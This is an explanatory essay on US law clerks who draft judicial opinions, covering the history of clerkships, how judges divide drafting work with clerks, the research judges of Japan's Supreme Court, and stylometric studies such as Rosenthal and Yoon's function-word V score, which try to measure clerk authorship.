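# Judicial opinions drafted by law clerks, and explanations given by someone other than the decider

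## What a judicial opinion is and who is said to write it

A judicial opinion is the text in which a court explains why it decided a case as it did. In the United States an opinion usually carries the name of one judge. In many chambers a law clerk writes the first draft. Clerks are usually recent law graduates who research and draft for a judge for a year or two. The judge then edits the draft, heavily in some chambers and hardly at all in others, and signs it. Lawyers have known about this for decades, though they seldom discuss it in public.

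### Judgment and opinion

A court produces both a judgment and an opinion, though everyday speech treats them as one thing. The judgment is the operative result, stating who wins and what must be done, and the opinion gives the reasons for it. Hartnett (1999), in *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion*, illustrates the difference with the standard form for a federal trial court's judgment, in which the fictional Ann Baxter recovers $300,000 from the fictional Charles Denver, with 3 per cent interest and costs. Denver owes the money even though the form is only a few lines long and contains no reasons.

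Courts often issue a judgment without an opinion. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) has disposed of appeals with the words "Affirmed. See Local Rule 21." In the three terms before Hartnett wrote, the Supreme Court decided 248 cases summarily, most of them without an opinion, and 274 with an opinion after hearing argument. The Judiciary Act of 1789, which set up the lower federal courts, required the courts' record-keepers to preserve orders and judgments but did not mention opinions. Congress did not provide for an official reporter of the Supreme Court's opinions until 1817. Before that, the justices often spoke from rough notes, and private publishers chose what to print. Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English chief justice, advised new judges to announce their judgments without giving reasons, because the judgments were probably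 right and the reasons probably wrong.

Hartnett distinguishes sharply between judgments and opinions to support a contested claim, that elected officials must obey the Supreme Court's judgments but need not accept its opinions as the last word on the Constitution. A reader can reject that claim and still accept the distinction, because the Court can reach a judgment without a majority agreeing on the reasons for it. Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 117*, recounts National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer, a 1949 case about whether citizens of the District of Columbia could use the federal courts to sue citizens of the states over claims under state law. Two justices thought they could because the District counts as a state under Article III, the part of the Constitution that deals with the federal courts. Three others thought Congress could open the courts to them whatever Article III provides.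 A majority of the Court rejected each argument, but the District's citizens still won by five votes to four because both groups voted for the same result.

Opinions nonetheless serve purposes that a bare judgment cannot. In an opinion, the court tells the losing party why it lost, which gives that party some ground for accepting the result as law and not just as the judge's preference. The reasons also guide later courts and lawyers advising clients in similar situations. SCOTUSblog's *Legal scholarship highlight* (2011), a summary of research by Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon, says that a Supreme Court opinion is important less for who won than for its reasoning. Higher courts and critics can also check the reasons for errors. The Japanese code of civil procedure, which Kamiya quotes in *Chōsakan*, makes missing or inconsistent reasons a ground of appeal in their own right.

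### Decider and explainer

Suppose a landlord evicts a tenant, who loses at trial and appeals. After argument, Judge Moreno and her two colleagues vote to reverse. Moreno tells her clerk she thinks the landlord sent the eviction notice too late. When the clerk starts writing, he finds an old precedent that excuses short delays. He also finds that the housing statute requires a signature and that nobody signed the notice. He drafts an opinion that rests on the missing signature. Moreno reads it, agrees with it, changes a few sentences and signs. The tenant keeps the apartment, and landlords across the state start signing their notices.

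Moreno and her colleagues are the deciders here because they settled the outcome. The clerk, who wrote the reasons for it, is the explainer. When Moreno signs, she adopts the clerk's text, meaning that she takes it as her own statement of reasons.

An opinion can justify a decision without describing how the judge reached it. It justifies the decision if the law and the facts support the result, no matter who thought of the support or when. To describe how she reached it, the opinion would have to report what she noticed, believed and weighed before she voted. Moreno based her vote on the late notice, but her opinion defends it on the basis of the missing signature, so the defence may be sound and still be a poor account of why she voted as she did.

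Even a judge who works alone can give reasons that differ from the ones that moved her. Posner (2023), for many years a federal appeals judge in Chicago and one of the few known for writing his own opinions, complains that judges tend not to be candid about how they decide. He writes that they like to say they merely apply the law to the facts, partly to deflect the anger of the losing side. This is one outspoken judge's testimony about his colleagues. Opinions also omit things for a more innocent reason, which official guidance on appellate opinions from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, treats as good practice. A judge has to consider all the facts and many authorities before reaching a conclusion, but the opinion's purpose is to communicate the decision and its supporting reasons, so it can leave out most of what the judge read. A judge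 who chooses which reasons to include has at least some memory of what moved her, whereas a clerk has only what the judge told him, the case file and his own sense of which argument will hold up.

### How American judges came to have clerks

The practice of hiring law clerks began with Horace Gray, who hired young law graduates and paid them himself, first on the highest court of Massachusetts and then, from 1882, on the Supreme Court of the United States. He called such an assistant his "secretary", according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff*. *Judicial Assistants or Junior Judges?* (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015) identifies the first in Washington as Thomas Russell, who had just graduated from Harvard Law School. In 1886 Congress gave every justice money for a stenographer. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who took Gray's seat in 1902, continued to hire young graduates, but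 most of Gray's and Holmes's colleagues did not. *‘Lost’ Clerks of the White Court Era* (Cushman, 2015) found that most justices under Chief Justice Edward White (1910–1921) employed private secretaries from local law schools, who did mainly clerical work and often stayed for years.

In 1919 Congress also paid for legally trained assistants, and named them "law clerks" to distinguish them from the stenographers. Judges of the federal appeals courts got one clerk each in 1930, although some senior judges thought such help unnecessary. Trial judges could have clerks from 1936, at first with a national limit of 35 and only where the senior judge of the region certified a need. Congress dropped the certification requirement in 1959.

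Clerks are usually said to have taken on steadily more responsibility in these years. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of Rosenthal and Yoon, the clerk was a stenographer in the late nineteenth century, a legal assistant in the 1920s, and from the 1950s something like an associate in a law firm. Good anecdotal evidence supports this account. Holmes wrote his opinions in longhand. Milton Handler, who clerked for Justice Harlan Fiske Stone in the 1926 term, insisted almost sixty years later that Stone never asked him to draft an opinion as such. By the end of the century, Chief Justice William Rehnquist acknowledged that he had a clerk write the first draft in nearly every case.

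According to Oldfather and Peppers, Gray's clerks were already preparing first drafts in the 1880s and arguing cases through with him before he heard them. Drafting by clerks is thus about as old as clerkship itself, but more judges came to rely on it, largely because of the number of cases. Ben Duniway, an appeals judge in the western states, testified in 1973 that when he joined his court in 1961 he had time to read every brief, pull books off the shelves, write, and occasionally put his feet on the desk and think, but that the situation was now quite different. Judge Diane Sykes, of the appeals court in Chicago, told a conference on law clerks in 2014 that heavy reliance on them was "a genie we're not going to put back in the bottle", since the caseload is too large and judges must explain their decisions in writing. Caseload explains less at the Supreme Court, where a justice writes seven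 to ten long opinions a year, although the Court must also sort through more than seven thousand requests for review.

Each associate justice may now hire four clerks, and the Chief Justice may hire five. The number for other federal judges depends on their chambers' staff budget. Term clerkships generally last one to two years, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Law Degree Required or Preferred Job Categories*, though some judges prefer career clerks, whom they expect to keep for more than four years.

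### "We do our own work"

Someone once asked Justice Louis Brandeis, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939, why people respected the Court. "Because we do our own work", he is supposed to have replied. Dane (2020), in *Law Clerks*, takes the remark from a lecture that Rehnquist gave in Mexico in 2001, and writes that Brandeis "purportedly" made it. Brandeis knew the alternative well, having been one of Gray's young assistants in Massachusetts (Journal of Supreme Court History, 2007). Dane, a law professor who once clerked for Justice William Brennan, thinks the remark still expresses the profession's ideal, even where practice no longer matches it. He recalls a dinner at which a senior English judge said with pride that she and her colleagues "do their own work".

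American judges rarely tell readers who drafted an opinion. Former clerks say they "worked on" a case, but seldom say in public that they wrote the opinion. Dane gives himself as an example. He wrote in the draft of a tribute to Brennan that the clerks usually drafted the justice's opinions and that Brennan "made few changes". The sentence does not appear in the published version, and for about twenty years Dane never considered being so frank again. He calls the practice an "open secret" that everyone in the trade knows but few discuss.

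Some judges have thanked a clerk by name for a draft, but nearly all of the known cases come from Milton Shadur, a federal trial judge in Chicago. Even Shadur did so in only a tiny fraction of the roughly 11,000 opinions he issued over 37 years. He added that he reviewed and reworked every draft "sentence by sentence (indeed, word by word)". This protected the clerk from blame if a higher court disagreed, and it kept the opinion Shadur's own. Whether other judges' silence conceals anything improper is disputed, and depends on what one thinks a judge promises by signing an opinion.

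### A court whose clerks are judges

Some courts give the drafting to experienced judges. The fifteen justices of the Supreme Court of Japan rely on research judges, called *chōsakan*. In 2010 there were thirty-seven, all career judges with at least ten years on the bench. The justices do not choose them. The court formally assigns them, but in practice its administrative secretariat does. They work for the court as a whole, in civil, criminal and administrative sections, and return to judging after four or five years.

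Kamiya, who interviewed current and former research judges, reports that they start on a case as soon as it is assigned, without waiting for a justice's instructions, and send the justice in charge a memorandum that may recommend an outcome. They also attend the justices' conferences, where they speak only when a justice speaks to them, and they use their notes to write the first draft of the court's decision. At the American court, only the nine justices may enter the conference room, according to *Workways of the United States Supreme Court* (2001), a talk one of them gave in New Zealand. An American clerk, unlike a Japanese research judge, therefore has to learn from the justice what was said there.

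That ought to bring the explanation closer to the discussion that produced the result. Another of the court's practices seems to separate the two. Kamiya, citing a former justice's memoir, reports that when a case goes to the full bench of fifteen, the research judge's memorandum usually comes with two draft decisions, one dismissing the appeal and one reversing the court below, so reasons for both outcomes are on paper before the justices have chosen either. Research judges do not help with minority opinions, so a dissenting justice in Tokyo does his own work.

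Research judges also publish commentaries on the cases they worked on. Lower courts and lawyers often read these as the court's true intention, though each is one research judge's personal work. Kamiya finds this odd in a country where judges like to cite the maxim that a judge should explain a judgment only through the opinion.

Observers disagree about how much power all this confers. David Law, an American scholar whom Dane cites, concluded that research judges are more influential, more confident and more independent of the justices than American clerks are. Critics in Japan speak of "adjudication by research judges". Kamiya guesses that their real influence is smaller than they like to suggest, and probably smaller than that of American clerks. Nobody in this exchange has a measurement. The comparison does show that the worry about clerks is not only about inexperience, since Japan's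 research judges are fully qualified to decide cases and critics still accuse them of usurping the justices' role.

Japan's Court Organization Law requires written decisions to express the opinion of every judge. In the United States, the judge's name at the head of the opinion implies much the same. In both countries, readers take the reasons to be the judges' own. That could mean that the judge thought of them or that they moved her to vote as she did. It could also mean only that she read them and agreed, or that she will answer for them if they turn out to be wrong. In the eviction case, the late notice moved Judge Moreno and her clerk thought of the missing signature, but the opinion is in the judge's name.

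## How a clerk's draft becomes a judge's opinion

In *Clerking for an Appellate Judge*, Wasby describes a federal appeal as moving from briefing and argument to a conference where the judges vote, and then to the assignment, circulation and release of the opinion. He writes that scholars know these steps well but know little about what happens inside a judge's chambers, where the clerk works.

For each opinion, someone has to choose the result (affirm or reverse), the legal rule the opinion applies, the ground for deciding the particular case, and the wording. In the eviction case, Judge Moreno and her colleagues chose only the result. The clerk chose the rule (a notice needs a signature), the ground (nobody had signed this one), and nearly all the words. Other chambers divide these choices differently, and a judge may divide them differently from case to case.

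### Before the vote

In many chambers, a clerk works on a case before the judge does. *Peek Behind the Curtain* describes the practice of Judge Callahan, of the federal appeals court for the western states. When a new batch of cases arrives, her four clerks read the briefs, examine the trial record and write a bench memo on each case, covering the facts, the history of the case, the issues and the arguments. James Wynn, an appeals judge in North Carolina, told the 2014 conference on law clerks that he relies on a clerk "to distill the important facts and summarize the black-letter law", meaning the settled rules. He said his own job is to make an informed choice.

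Nobody has chosen a result at this stage, though the clerk may recommend one. But the clerk has already picked out which questions look important, and Wasby, in an essay that Oldfather and Peppers excerpt, counts this framing as an important effect in itself. Some bench memos go to all three members of the panel rather than to one judge, and then one clerk's list of issues reaches everyone who will vote. If Moreno's clerk had spotted the missing signature while writing the bench memo, Moreno might have voted to reverse because of it, and her opinion would then have described her own reasoning.

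At oral argument the judges question the lawyers, sometimes with questions that a clerk wrote. Timothy Johnson, David Stras and Ryan Black, also writing in the collection from Oldfather and Peppers, studied 94 clerk-written questions that Justice Harry Blackmun asked in the Supreme Court. Of these, 51 were about policy and 12 about precedent. Such questions don't decide the case, but they affect which grounds the lawyers spend their limited time on.

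The judges then meet and vote without their clerks. On a panel of three, two votes decide the result. The judges often discuss the reasons as well, but they don't have to agree on them or work them out in detail. One judge in the majority takes on the opinion and goes back to chambers to tell a clerk what to write.

### Instructions and the first draft

How much the clerk chooses depends on what the judge says at this point. She may name the ground, list the precedents and sketch an outline, or she may give only the result. Occasionally she has not yet decided the result. Wasby quotes a note from Judge Alfred Goodwin to his clerk about a drug case in which the police searched a car and then a house. "I'm at a crossroad here", Goodwin wrote. He could hold that the car search was unlawful and tainted what followed, or that it was lawful and gave the police good reason for an arrest. A clerk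 who answers such a note helps choose the result, the rule and the ground.

It seems unusual for a clerk to change a judge's mind about the outcome. Goodwin spoke of "one case each year" in which a clerk's view prevailed over his own first inclination. Wasby thinks clerks more often influence how a judge reaches an outcome she has already chosen.

While writing the draft, the clerk makes choices that nobody discussed. Artemus Ward and David Weiden, who wrote a history of Supreme Court clerks, describe these choices as structural, stylistic and sometimes substantive, in a passage that Dane quotes. The wording affects the rule, because later readers take the rule from the words. Moreno may never have thought about whether a typed name counts as a signature on an eviction notice. If the clerk writes that the notice needs "a signature", a landlord may try typing his name at the bottom, whereas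 "a handwritten signature" would require him to sign by hand.

### Editing, comments and signature

The judge can change any of these choices when she edits. David Stras, then a justice of the Minnesota Supreme Court, told the 2014 conference that he rewrites a lot of his clerks' work. The law firm Schlam Stone (2014) reports that Judge Pierre Leval's clerks, at the appeals court in New York, do the initial research and drafting, then pass the opinion back and forth with him. After several rounds, the judge and clerks may find it hard to say who made which choice.

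A judge editing a draft can see an awkward sentence or a weak argument, however, without knowing the file or the law well. She needs that knowledge to notice that the clerk left out a better ground, and acquiring it takes time. Lat's *How Should a Judge Be*, a 2016 essay defending judges who edit, cites figures from Judge Beverly Martin, whose appeals court covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Each active judge there took part in an average of 723 decisions on the merits in a recent year, or about two a day including weekends, though each judge is the assigned author of only some of them.

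When the judge is satisfied with the draft, she sends it to her colleagues. Murphy writes in *Marshaling the Court* that a Supreme Court justice who wants the Court to adopt a policy must persuade at least four others to join the opinion as well as to vote the same way. On a three-judge panel, the author needs one other judge to join. A colleague can therefore bargain for a narrower rule, a different ground or the removal of a paragraph. That colleague's clerk reads the draft too, and Wasby notes that clerks' comments on another judge's opinion may also have an effect.

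Even the result can change until the court releases the opinion. Richard Posner, later an appeals judge in Chicago, clerked for Justice William Brennan. In an interview with Ron Collins, excerpted on Election Law Blog, Posner recalls drafting an opinion that reversed the lower court because he mistakenly thought the justices had voted to reverse. They had voted to affirm. Brennan read the draft, called it persuasive and said he would try to change the Court's mind, and the Court reversed by seven votes to two. Posner does not recall hearing how Brennan changed the other justices' minds. In his account, the clerk's explanation came before the Court's decision, though the justices were still free to reject the draft.

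When the judge signs the draft, she adopts the whole text, including choices she made, ones she noticed and approved, and ones she never noticed. Readers of the published opinion cannot tell which are which.

### Three kinds of judge

For *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges*, Gulati and Posner (2016) interviewed seventy-five federal appeals judges about how they divide this work. They interviewed most by telephone and a few in person, and did not name them in the results. The paper describes three kinds of judge.

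The editing judge tells a clerk the outcome, gives some guidance, and edits the clerk's draft. She typically hires four new clerks each year. The authoring judge writes the first draft herself and gives it to a clerk, who suggests changes and looks for issues that need more thought. She then revises the draft and may ask the clerk to do more research. The delegating judge also edits clerks' drafts, but puts a junior manager, often a career clerk, between herself and the newer clerks.

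Editing was the most common style among the judges interviewed, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *New Working Paper Examines Staff Management by Federal Appellate Judges*, and Gulati and Posner call it the standard model. Most judges regarded the authoring style as a relic of Learned Hand and Henry Friendly, two celebrated appeals judges in New York, and as unrealistic with a modern caseload. Seventy-five conversations can show which style is most common, but they are weak evidence for the percentage of judges who use each. Lat thinks the three kinds of judge can be reduced to two, those who write and those who manage. That is right about who does the writing, but it may understate the role of the career clerk, who knows the judge's habits and could settle the ground of decision with a junior colleague before the judge sees a draft.

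Judges with heavy caseloads can still write their own opinions. Kermit Lipez, of the appeals court for New England, has said that he could do without clerks, but that his opinions would be much shorter and more conclusory. In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, Posner (2013) gives judges' earlier careers as another reason why so few of them write. A typical appeals judge comes from a law firm or a prosecutor's office, where junior lawyers write the first drafts, and by the time he is appointed he has not written one for years. If Posner is right, many new judges would probably edit rather than write even with fewer cases.

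Posner was an authoring judge, for reasons related to how writing affects thinking. He wrote the first draft and had his clerks criticise it. His colleague Frank Easterbrook reportedly also wrote his own opinions. At the Supreme Court, Justice John Paul Stevens had a reputation for writing his own first drafts, at least much of the time. When asked about writing his own drafts, Friendly said that "they pay me to do that". Leval clerked for Friendly and admired him, but Leval's own clerks write the first drafts. He blames the number of cases and the length of modern statutes.

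Brennan made few changes and was nearer the other end. Dane recalls that he gave his clerks "tremendous latitude and responsibility" but also made clear, gently and with humour, that he was in charge. Dane, who was there, did not think Brennan had handed over the opinion, although a count of his edits would suggest that he had. But this is a former clerk's affectionate memory, and we can't learn from it how often Brennan would have chosen a different ground if he had started from a blank page.

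In a 1997 case about a state prisoner's challenge to his detention, Judge Milton Shadur credited his clerk Dennis Devine in print with having "identified and addressed" many of the difficulties in the law. Identifying a difficulty means deciding what the opinion has to discuss. Devine therefore did more than find words for points the judge already had in mind, even though Shadur said he reworked every sentence and read every authority cited.

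### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Writers on clerks often repeat that as many as 95 per cent of federal judges delegate the drafting of opinions. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) attributes the figure to "one study". Lat, who founded that website, writes in his essay that a 2013 study found that 95 per cent of surveyed federal judges assign the drafting to law clerks. His footnote cites page 326 of the source in the preceding note, but that source is a book from 1980, so the reference must be a mistake. The intended source is very probably *Surgeons or Scribes?* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2014), an article that Lat cites three notes earlier and that begins on page 313, which fits the page number. It reports a survey of federal appeals judges, so the percentage would describe the appeals judges who answered, not the federal bench as a whole.

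*Inside Judicial Chambers* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2008) reports an earlier survey of federal trial judges by the same researchers. In 2006 they wrote to all of the roughly 956 judges and received 311 replies. One question listed possible duties and asked the judges to check those that their clerks performed. Drafting memoranda and orders on dispositive motions, which are requests that can end a case without a trial, was among the duties that 303 judges checked. That is 97 per cent of those who replied, and a little under a third of those who received the survey.

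On the survey, a judge who dictates a detailed outline and rewrites the result checks the same box as a judge who hands over the file and signs the draft that comes back. The survey had no question about whether judges supplied an outline, the governing precedents or the preferred outcome, though Peppers and colleagues assume that many did. Of the judges surveyed, 81 per cent said that trial judges did not depend too much on their clerks. Even Lat, in *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks*, warns of judges who delegate too much responsibility, and a checklist cannot distinguish those judges from Shadur.

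Lat compares the figure of 95 per cent, the share of judges who assign drafting to clerks, with a 1976 study's finding that judges of the western appeals court wrote most of their own opinions. Judges' accounts leave little doubt that practice changed in between. But the size of the change can't be calculated from these two findings, because the earlier one is about the share of opinions that judges wrote, not the share of judges who assign drafting.

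### When the judge says only "affirm"

In a history of Supreme Court clerks that Dane quotes, Todd Peppers observes that a litigant can win on a narrow jurisdictional ground or through a complex doctrinal test, and that the clerk often chooses which.

Suppose a city bans people from handing out leaflets in front of its library. Police once ordered a man named Ruiz to leave, and he sues. He has since moved out of the state but visits now and then, and he asks only for an order barring the city from enforcing the ban against him in future. The trial judge dismisses the case for two reasons: Ruiz has no fixed plan to return, so he lacks standing (a personal stake that entitles him to sue), and the ban is constitutional anyway. Ruiz appeals. Judge Moreno's panel votes to affirm, and she gives her clerk a one-word instruction, "Affirm."

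The clerk can write a short draft arguing that the visitor lacks standing. Someone who visits occasionally and has no definite plans cannot ask a court for an order about the future, so the suit fails and the court has no power to consider the ban. Or he can write a longer draft about leaflets. He first has to argue that occasional visits are enough for standing, because a federal court must be sure of its power to hear a case before it reaches the merits. He then proposes a test, which the library's ban passes, that a city may forbid leaflets at the entrance to a public building if it forbids them whatever their message and leaves people another spot within sight of the door.

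Both drafts end with "Affirmed", so Ruiz loses either way. But if the court publishes the opinion, trial judges throughout its region will have to follow it, and the choice of draft will affect how they rule in later cases.

| Later case | After the standing draft | After the leaflet draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz books a visit for next month and sues again | He may have standing now, and no ruling on the ban stands in his way | He has already lost on the merits |
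| A local resident who hands out leaflets every Saturday challenges the same ban | The trial judge must work out whether the ban is constitutional | The trial judge must uphold the ban |
| Another city bans leaflets outside its hospital | The trial judge gets no help from Ruiz's case | The trial judge must apply the new test |
| An occasional visitor challenges an unrelated city rule | The trial judge must dismiss the suit | The suit can go ahead |

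The last row is easy to overlook. To rule on the ban, the clerk had to take a generous view of standing, which will allow people who have never held a leaflet to sue. Moreno may like the test but dislike this consequence, or she may not notice it because the draft supports the result she voted for. Her colleagues may notice it when the draft circulates. She could also have prevented the problem by adding two words, "on standing", to her instructions.

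Most federal appeals do not give a clerk this much power over later cases. Published opinions of the federal appeals courts are binding precedent, and unpublished ones are not (Varsava 2024). Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that more than 87 per cent of federal appeals over five years ended in unpublished opinions, which usually contain abbreviated reasoning. If Ruiz's case were among them, either draft would settle his appeal without binding a judge in the resident's case. Alex Kozinski, then a judge of the western appeals court, argued in a 2004 letter that lawyers should not even cite such opinions as the court's views. He wrote that any nuance in the language most likely did not reflect what the three judges thought.

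## Measuring clerk authorship from writing style

A published opinion carries a judge's name whoever drafted it, and surveys of judges' habits cannot identify who drafted a particular opinion. Some researchers have therefore turned to stylometry, which infers who wrote a text from measurable habits of style. In its best-known result, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts in 1964 to conclude that James Madison, not Alexander Hamilton, probably wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, unsigned essays defending the new American Constitution.

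### Why common words identify a writer

An opinion about the sale of a racehorse will probably contain the word "stallion" no matter who writes it. To tell writers apart, a researcher needs words whose frequency depends as little as possible on the subject, such as the function words "the", "but", "which" and "not". A writer probably uses "with" about as often in a recipe as in an article on oil prices. The choice of function words is also largely habit, so someone who prefers "whilst" to "while" will probably do so on any topic. Mosteller and Wallace found those two words very useful for distinguishing writers.

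Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician, and Albert Yoon, a law professor, applied the idea to the Supreme Court in the research that SCOTUSblog summarised. They published it in two articles, *Judicial Ghostwriting* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2011) and a more technical companion, *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions using function words* (2011). They used 63 of the 70 function words on Mosteller and Wallace's list, leaving out those, such as "upon" and "shall", that are too rare in the Court's opinions.

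They mainly wanted to measure how much a justice's style varies from one opinion to the next. Suppose Judge Moreno writes "which" about four times in every thousand words, while one of her clerks writes it twice and another seven times. If Moreno drafts everything herself, the rate will stay fairly close to four. If the clerks draft and she edits lightly, some opinions will be near two and others near seven, and next year's clerks will bring different habits. So more drafters should mean more variation, provided that the clerks write differently from one another and editing doesn't remove the differences.

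### The V score

For each justice, Rosenthal and Yoon first work out how often a function word would appear in each opinion if the justice used it at the same rate everywhere. Let wᵢ be the number of words in opinion i, cᵢⱼ the number of times function word j appears in it, and K the number of opinions. The expected count is

eᵢⱼ = wᵢ × (c₁ⱼ + … + c_Kⱼ) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

They square the gap between the actual and the expected count, divide by the expected count, and add up the results for every word in every opinion. Finally they divide by the total that chance alone would produce on average:

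V = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)² / eᵢⱼ ] / [ 63 (K − 1) ]

The sum over j covers the 63 function words plus one more category for all the other words.

Suppose "which" appears 36 times across two opinions, one of 2,000 words and one of 4,000. At a constant rate, it would appear 12 times in the short opinion and 24 times in the long one. If the real counts are 20 and 16, the word adds 64/12 + 64/24 = 8 to the sum, compared with about 1 from chance alone.

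A justice whose word counts varied only as random draws from a single set of rates would therefore have a V of about 1. Rosenthal and Yoon checked this by generating 200 documents of randomly chosen words, ten times over, and got an average V of 1.005. No real justice scores close to 1. Stephen Breyer, with 125 majority opinions, scores 3.06. Even people who write alone don't use words like random draws, so a justice's V is informative mainly when compared with other justices' scores.

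To compare two justices, the two researchers draw 100 of one justice's opinions at random, allowing repeats, and calculate V. They do this a thousand times for each justice, then count how often one justice's score exceeds the other's. In the technical article's data, which cover 1991 to 2009, Anthony Kennedy's opinions were more variable than Antonin Scalia's in over 99.99 per cent of the comparisons. Scalia had a reputation for writing his own opinions and Kennedy for relying on clerks.

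### Scores and reputations

*Judicial Ghostwriting* reports scores for the Supreme Court's whole history and, for comparison, for the appeals judges Posner and Easterbrook, who write their own opinions. The scores below are for the Supreme Court's majority opinions and for all the opinions collected from the two appeals judges.

| Judge | Account of who drafted | Average words per opinion | V |
|---|---|---|---|
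| Easterbrook | Writes nearly all his own | 2,400 | 2.42 |
| Douglas | Said he wrote his own | 2,069 | 2.53 |
| Posner | Writes his own | 2,714 | 2.60 |
| Rehnquist | Clerks drafted almost all | 3,458 | 3.01 |
| Scalia | Reputed to write his own | 4,317 | 3.08 |
| Brennan | Clerks usually drafted | 3,594 | 3.23 |
| Stevens | Reputed to write his own first drafts | 4,231 | 3.30 |
| Marshall | Reputed to delegate most drafting | 3,520 | 3.33 |
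| Blackmun | Gave clerks unusual control | 4,353 | 3.70 |
| Kennedy | Reputed to rely on clerks | 5,061 | 3.73 |
| O'Connor | Little written about it | 4,878 | 3.85 |

Holmes, who wrote in longhand, has the lowest score of any justice, 1.78. Douglas scores 2.53 and Blackmun 3.70. The scores at the ends of the range agree with what historians have written about these justices' chambers.

Scores in the middle of the range agree less well with what is known about how the justices worked. Rehnquist and William Brennan both left most first drafts to their clerks, yet they score lower than John Paul Stevens, who was known for drafting his own. The technical article suggests that Stevens may have relied on clerks more than people believe. That is possible, but the same explanation could be used to defend a faulty measure. The article also tests whether V rises when several writers' work is pooled.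 In that test, it treats Rehnquist as a justice believed to write his own opinions, which contradicts his own account.

V also rose over time, from 2.66 for the Court under Chief Justice White (1910–1921) to 2.92 under Earl Warren (1953–1969), 3.38 under Warren Burger, 3.56 under Rehnquist and 3.59 in the first years under John Roberts. Rosenthal and Yoon date the start of the steady increase to 1950, about when clerks are usually said to have taken on more of the drafting.

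### Longer opinions and higher scores

The Court's opinions also became much longer in these decades, and length can raise V by itself. In the example above, "which" appeared 20 times in 2,000 words and 16 times in 4,000. If both opinions were twice as long and the writer used the word at the same rates, the counts would be 40 and 32, against expected counts of 24 and 48, and the word would add 16 to the sum instead of 8. The amount expected from chance would still be about 1, so the score would be higher even though the style was no more variable.

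Rosenthal and Yoon rejected some other measures because the length of opinions would distort them, but V corrects only for the effect of length on chance variation. The average majority opinion grew from 2,766 words under Warren to 4,384 under Rehnquist. If the part of V above 1 grew in proportion to length, length alone would have raised the score from 2.92 to about 4.0, more than it actually rose.

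After the same adjustment, the two appeals judges, who are known to write their own opinions, no longer look more consistent than the justices who supposedly don't. Posner's score exceeds 1 by 1.60, or 0.59 for every thousand words in his average opinion. Easterbrook's figure is also 0.59, compared with 0.58 for O'Connor, 0.54 for Kennedy and 0.48 for Scalia.

Strict proportion is probably too severe a correction, because a long opinion usually has passages of fact, procedure and argument whose differences partly cancel out. A better test would cut every opinion into pieces of equal size before calculating V. The technical article does this with books, using pieces of 2,000 words for Thoreau's *Walden* and Mill's *On Liberty* and somewhat different units for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Mixing the works always raised the score, which supports the basic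 idea that more writers produce more variation. But Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which has a single author, scores 2.675 in pieces of 2,000 words, higher than Posner's collected opinions.

Dissents offer more support for the theory. Kennedy's dissents have a V of 2.51, against 4.12 for his majority opinions in the same data. His dissents are also shorter, but their excess over 1 is still smaller per thousand words, at 0.43 against 0.59. Stevens's opinions show no such gap after this adjustment for length. The technical article predicted lower scores for dissents because they are more focused and a justice is more likely to write them alone. *Judicial Ghostwriting*, by the same two researchers, reports the pattern and adds that "an intuitive explanation for this escapes us".

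Rosenthal and Yoon also calculate V separately for each year, on the theory that a justice who delegates will change style when the clerks change. The yearly scores vary widely for O'Connor (a standard deviation of 0.71) and Kennedy (0.62) but little for Posner (0.14) and Easterbrook (0.18). However, Kennedy wrote about nine majority opinions a year and Posner about eighty, and a score calculated from nine opinions will vary more than one calculated from eighty, whoever drafts them.

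### Drafts from two chambers

A reputation is a poor check on a statistic because it may be wrong. Knowing which clerk worked on which opinion would be better. *Ghostwriters on the court?* (Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman, 2002) came closer to this by studying the first drafts that Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall sent to their colleagues in the Supreme Court's 1985 term. Powell and several clerks took part in writing each of his opinions, while Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to his clerks. Rosenthal and Yoon's technical article repeats a story that someone once told Marshall he had taken a different position on privacy in one of his own opinions. He supposedly answered that the opinion was a former clerk's, not his.

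The sample consisted of 71 opinions and nine clerks, according to *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2016). The researchers used Powell's office records to identify the clerk who drafted each of his opinions. For Marshall, they assumed that the clerk who wrote the bench memo also drafted the opinion. They measured eight features of each draft, including average sentence length, the frequency of footnotes, and the number of different words as a share of all words. (In "The boy threw the ball", four of the five words are different, so the share is 0.80.) To compare two drafts, they added up the squared differences on the eight features.

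Individual clerks' styles showed up in both chambers, more clearly in Marshall's than in Powell's. The difference fits what people said about the two justices. It may mean that Powell contributed more to his opinions, or that his clerks revised one another's drafts until no single clerk's habits stood out. Rosenthal and Yoon similarly object that first drafts may reveal more about how clerks collaborate than about how much the justice relies on them. Their own measure has the same problem. If four clerks revise every opinion, the opinions may be uniform in style and have a low V even though the justice wrote none of them.

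Wahlbeck and colleagues also found clerks' styles easier to detect in separate opinions, such as dissents, than in majority opinions. This seems to conflict with the idea that dissents have a more consistent style because the justice writes them personally. The two findings concern different justices, so both could be right, but a low score for dissents doesn't show that clerks didn't help write them.

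### Citing oneself

In 2005, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati tried to find out which federal appeals judges wrote their own opinions. According to Carlson and colleagues, the study covered 98 judges active between 1998 and 2000. Choi and Gulati first used a program that compresses files by finding repeated patterns. Two texts by the same writer should compress well together because they share more patterns. The researchers expected Posner, Easterbrook and Michael Boudin, an appeals judge in Boston, to rank as especially consistent, but none of the rankings showed this.

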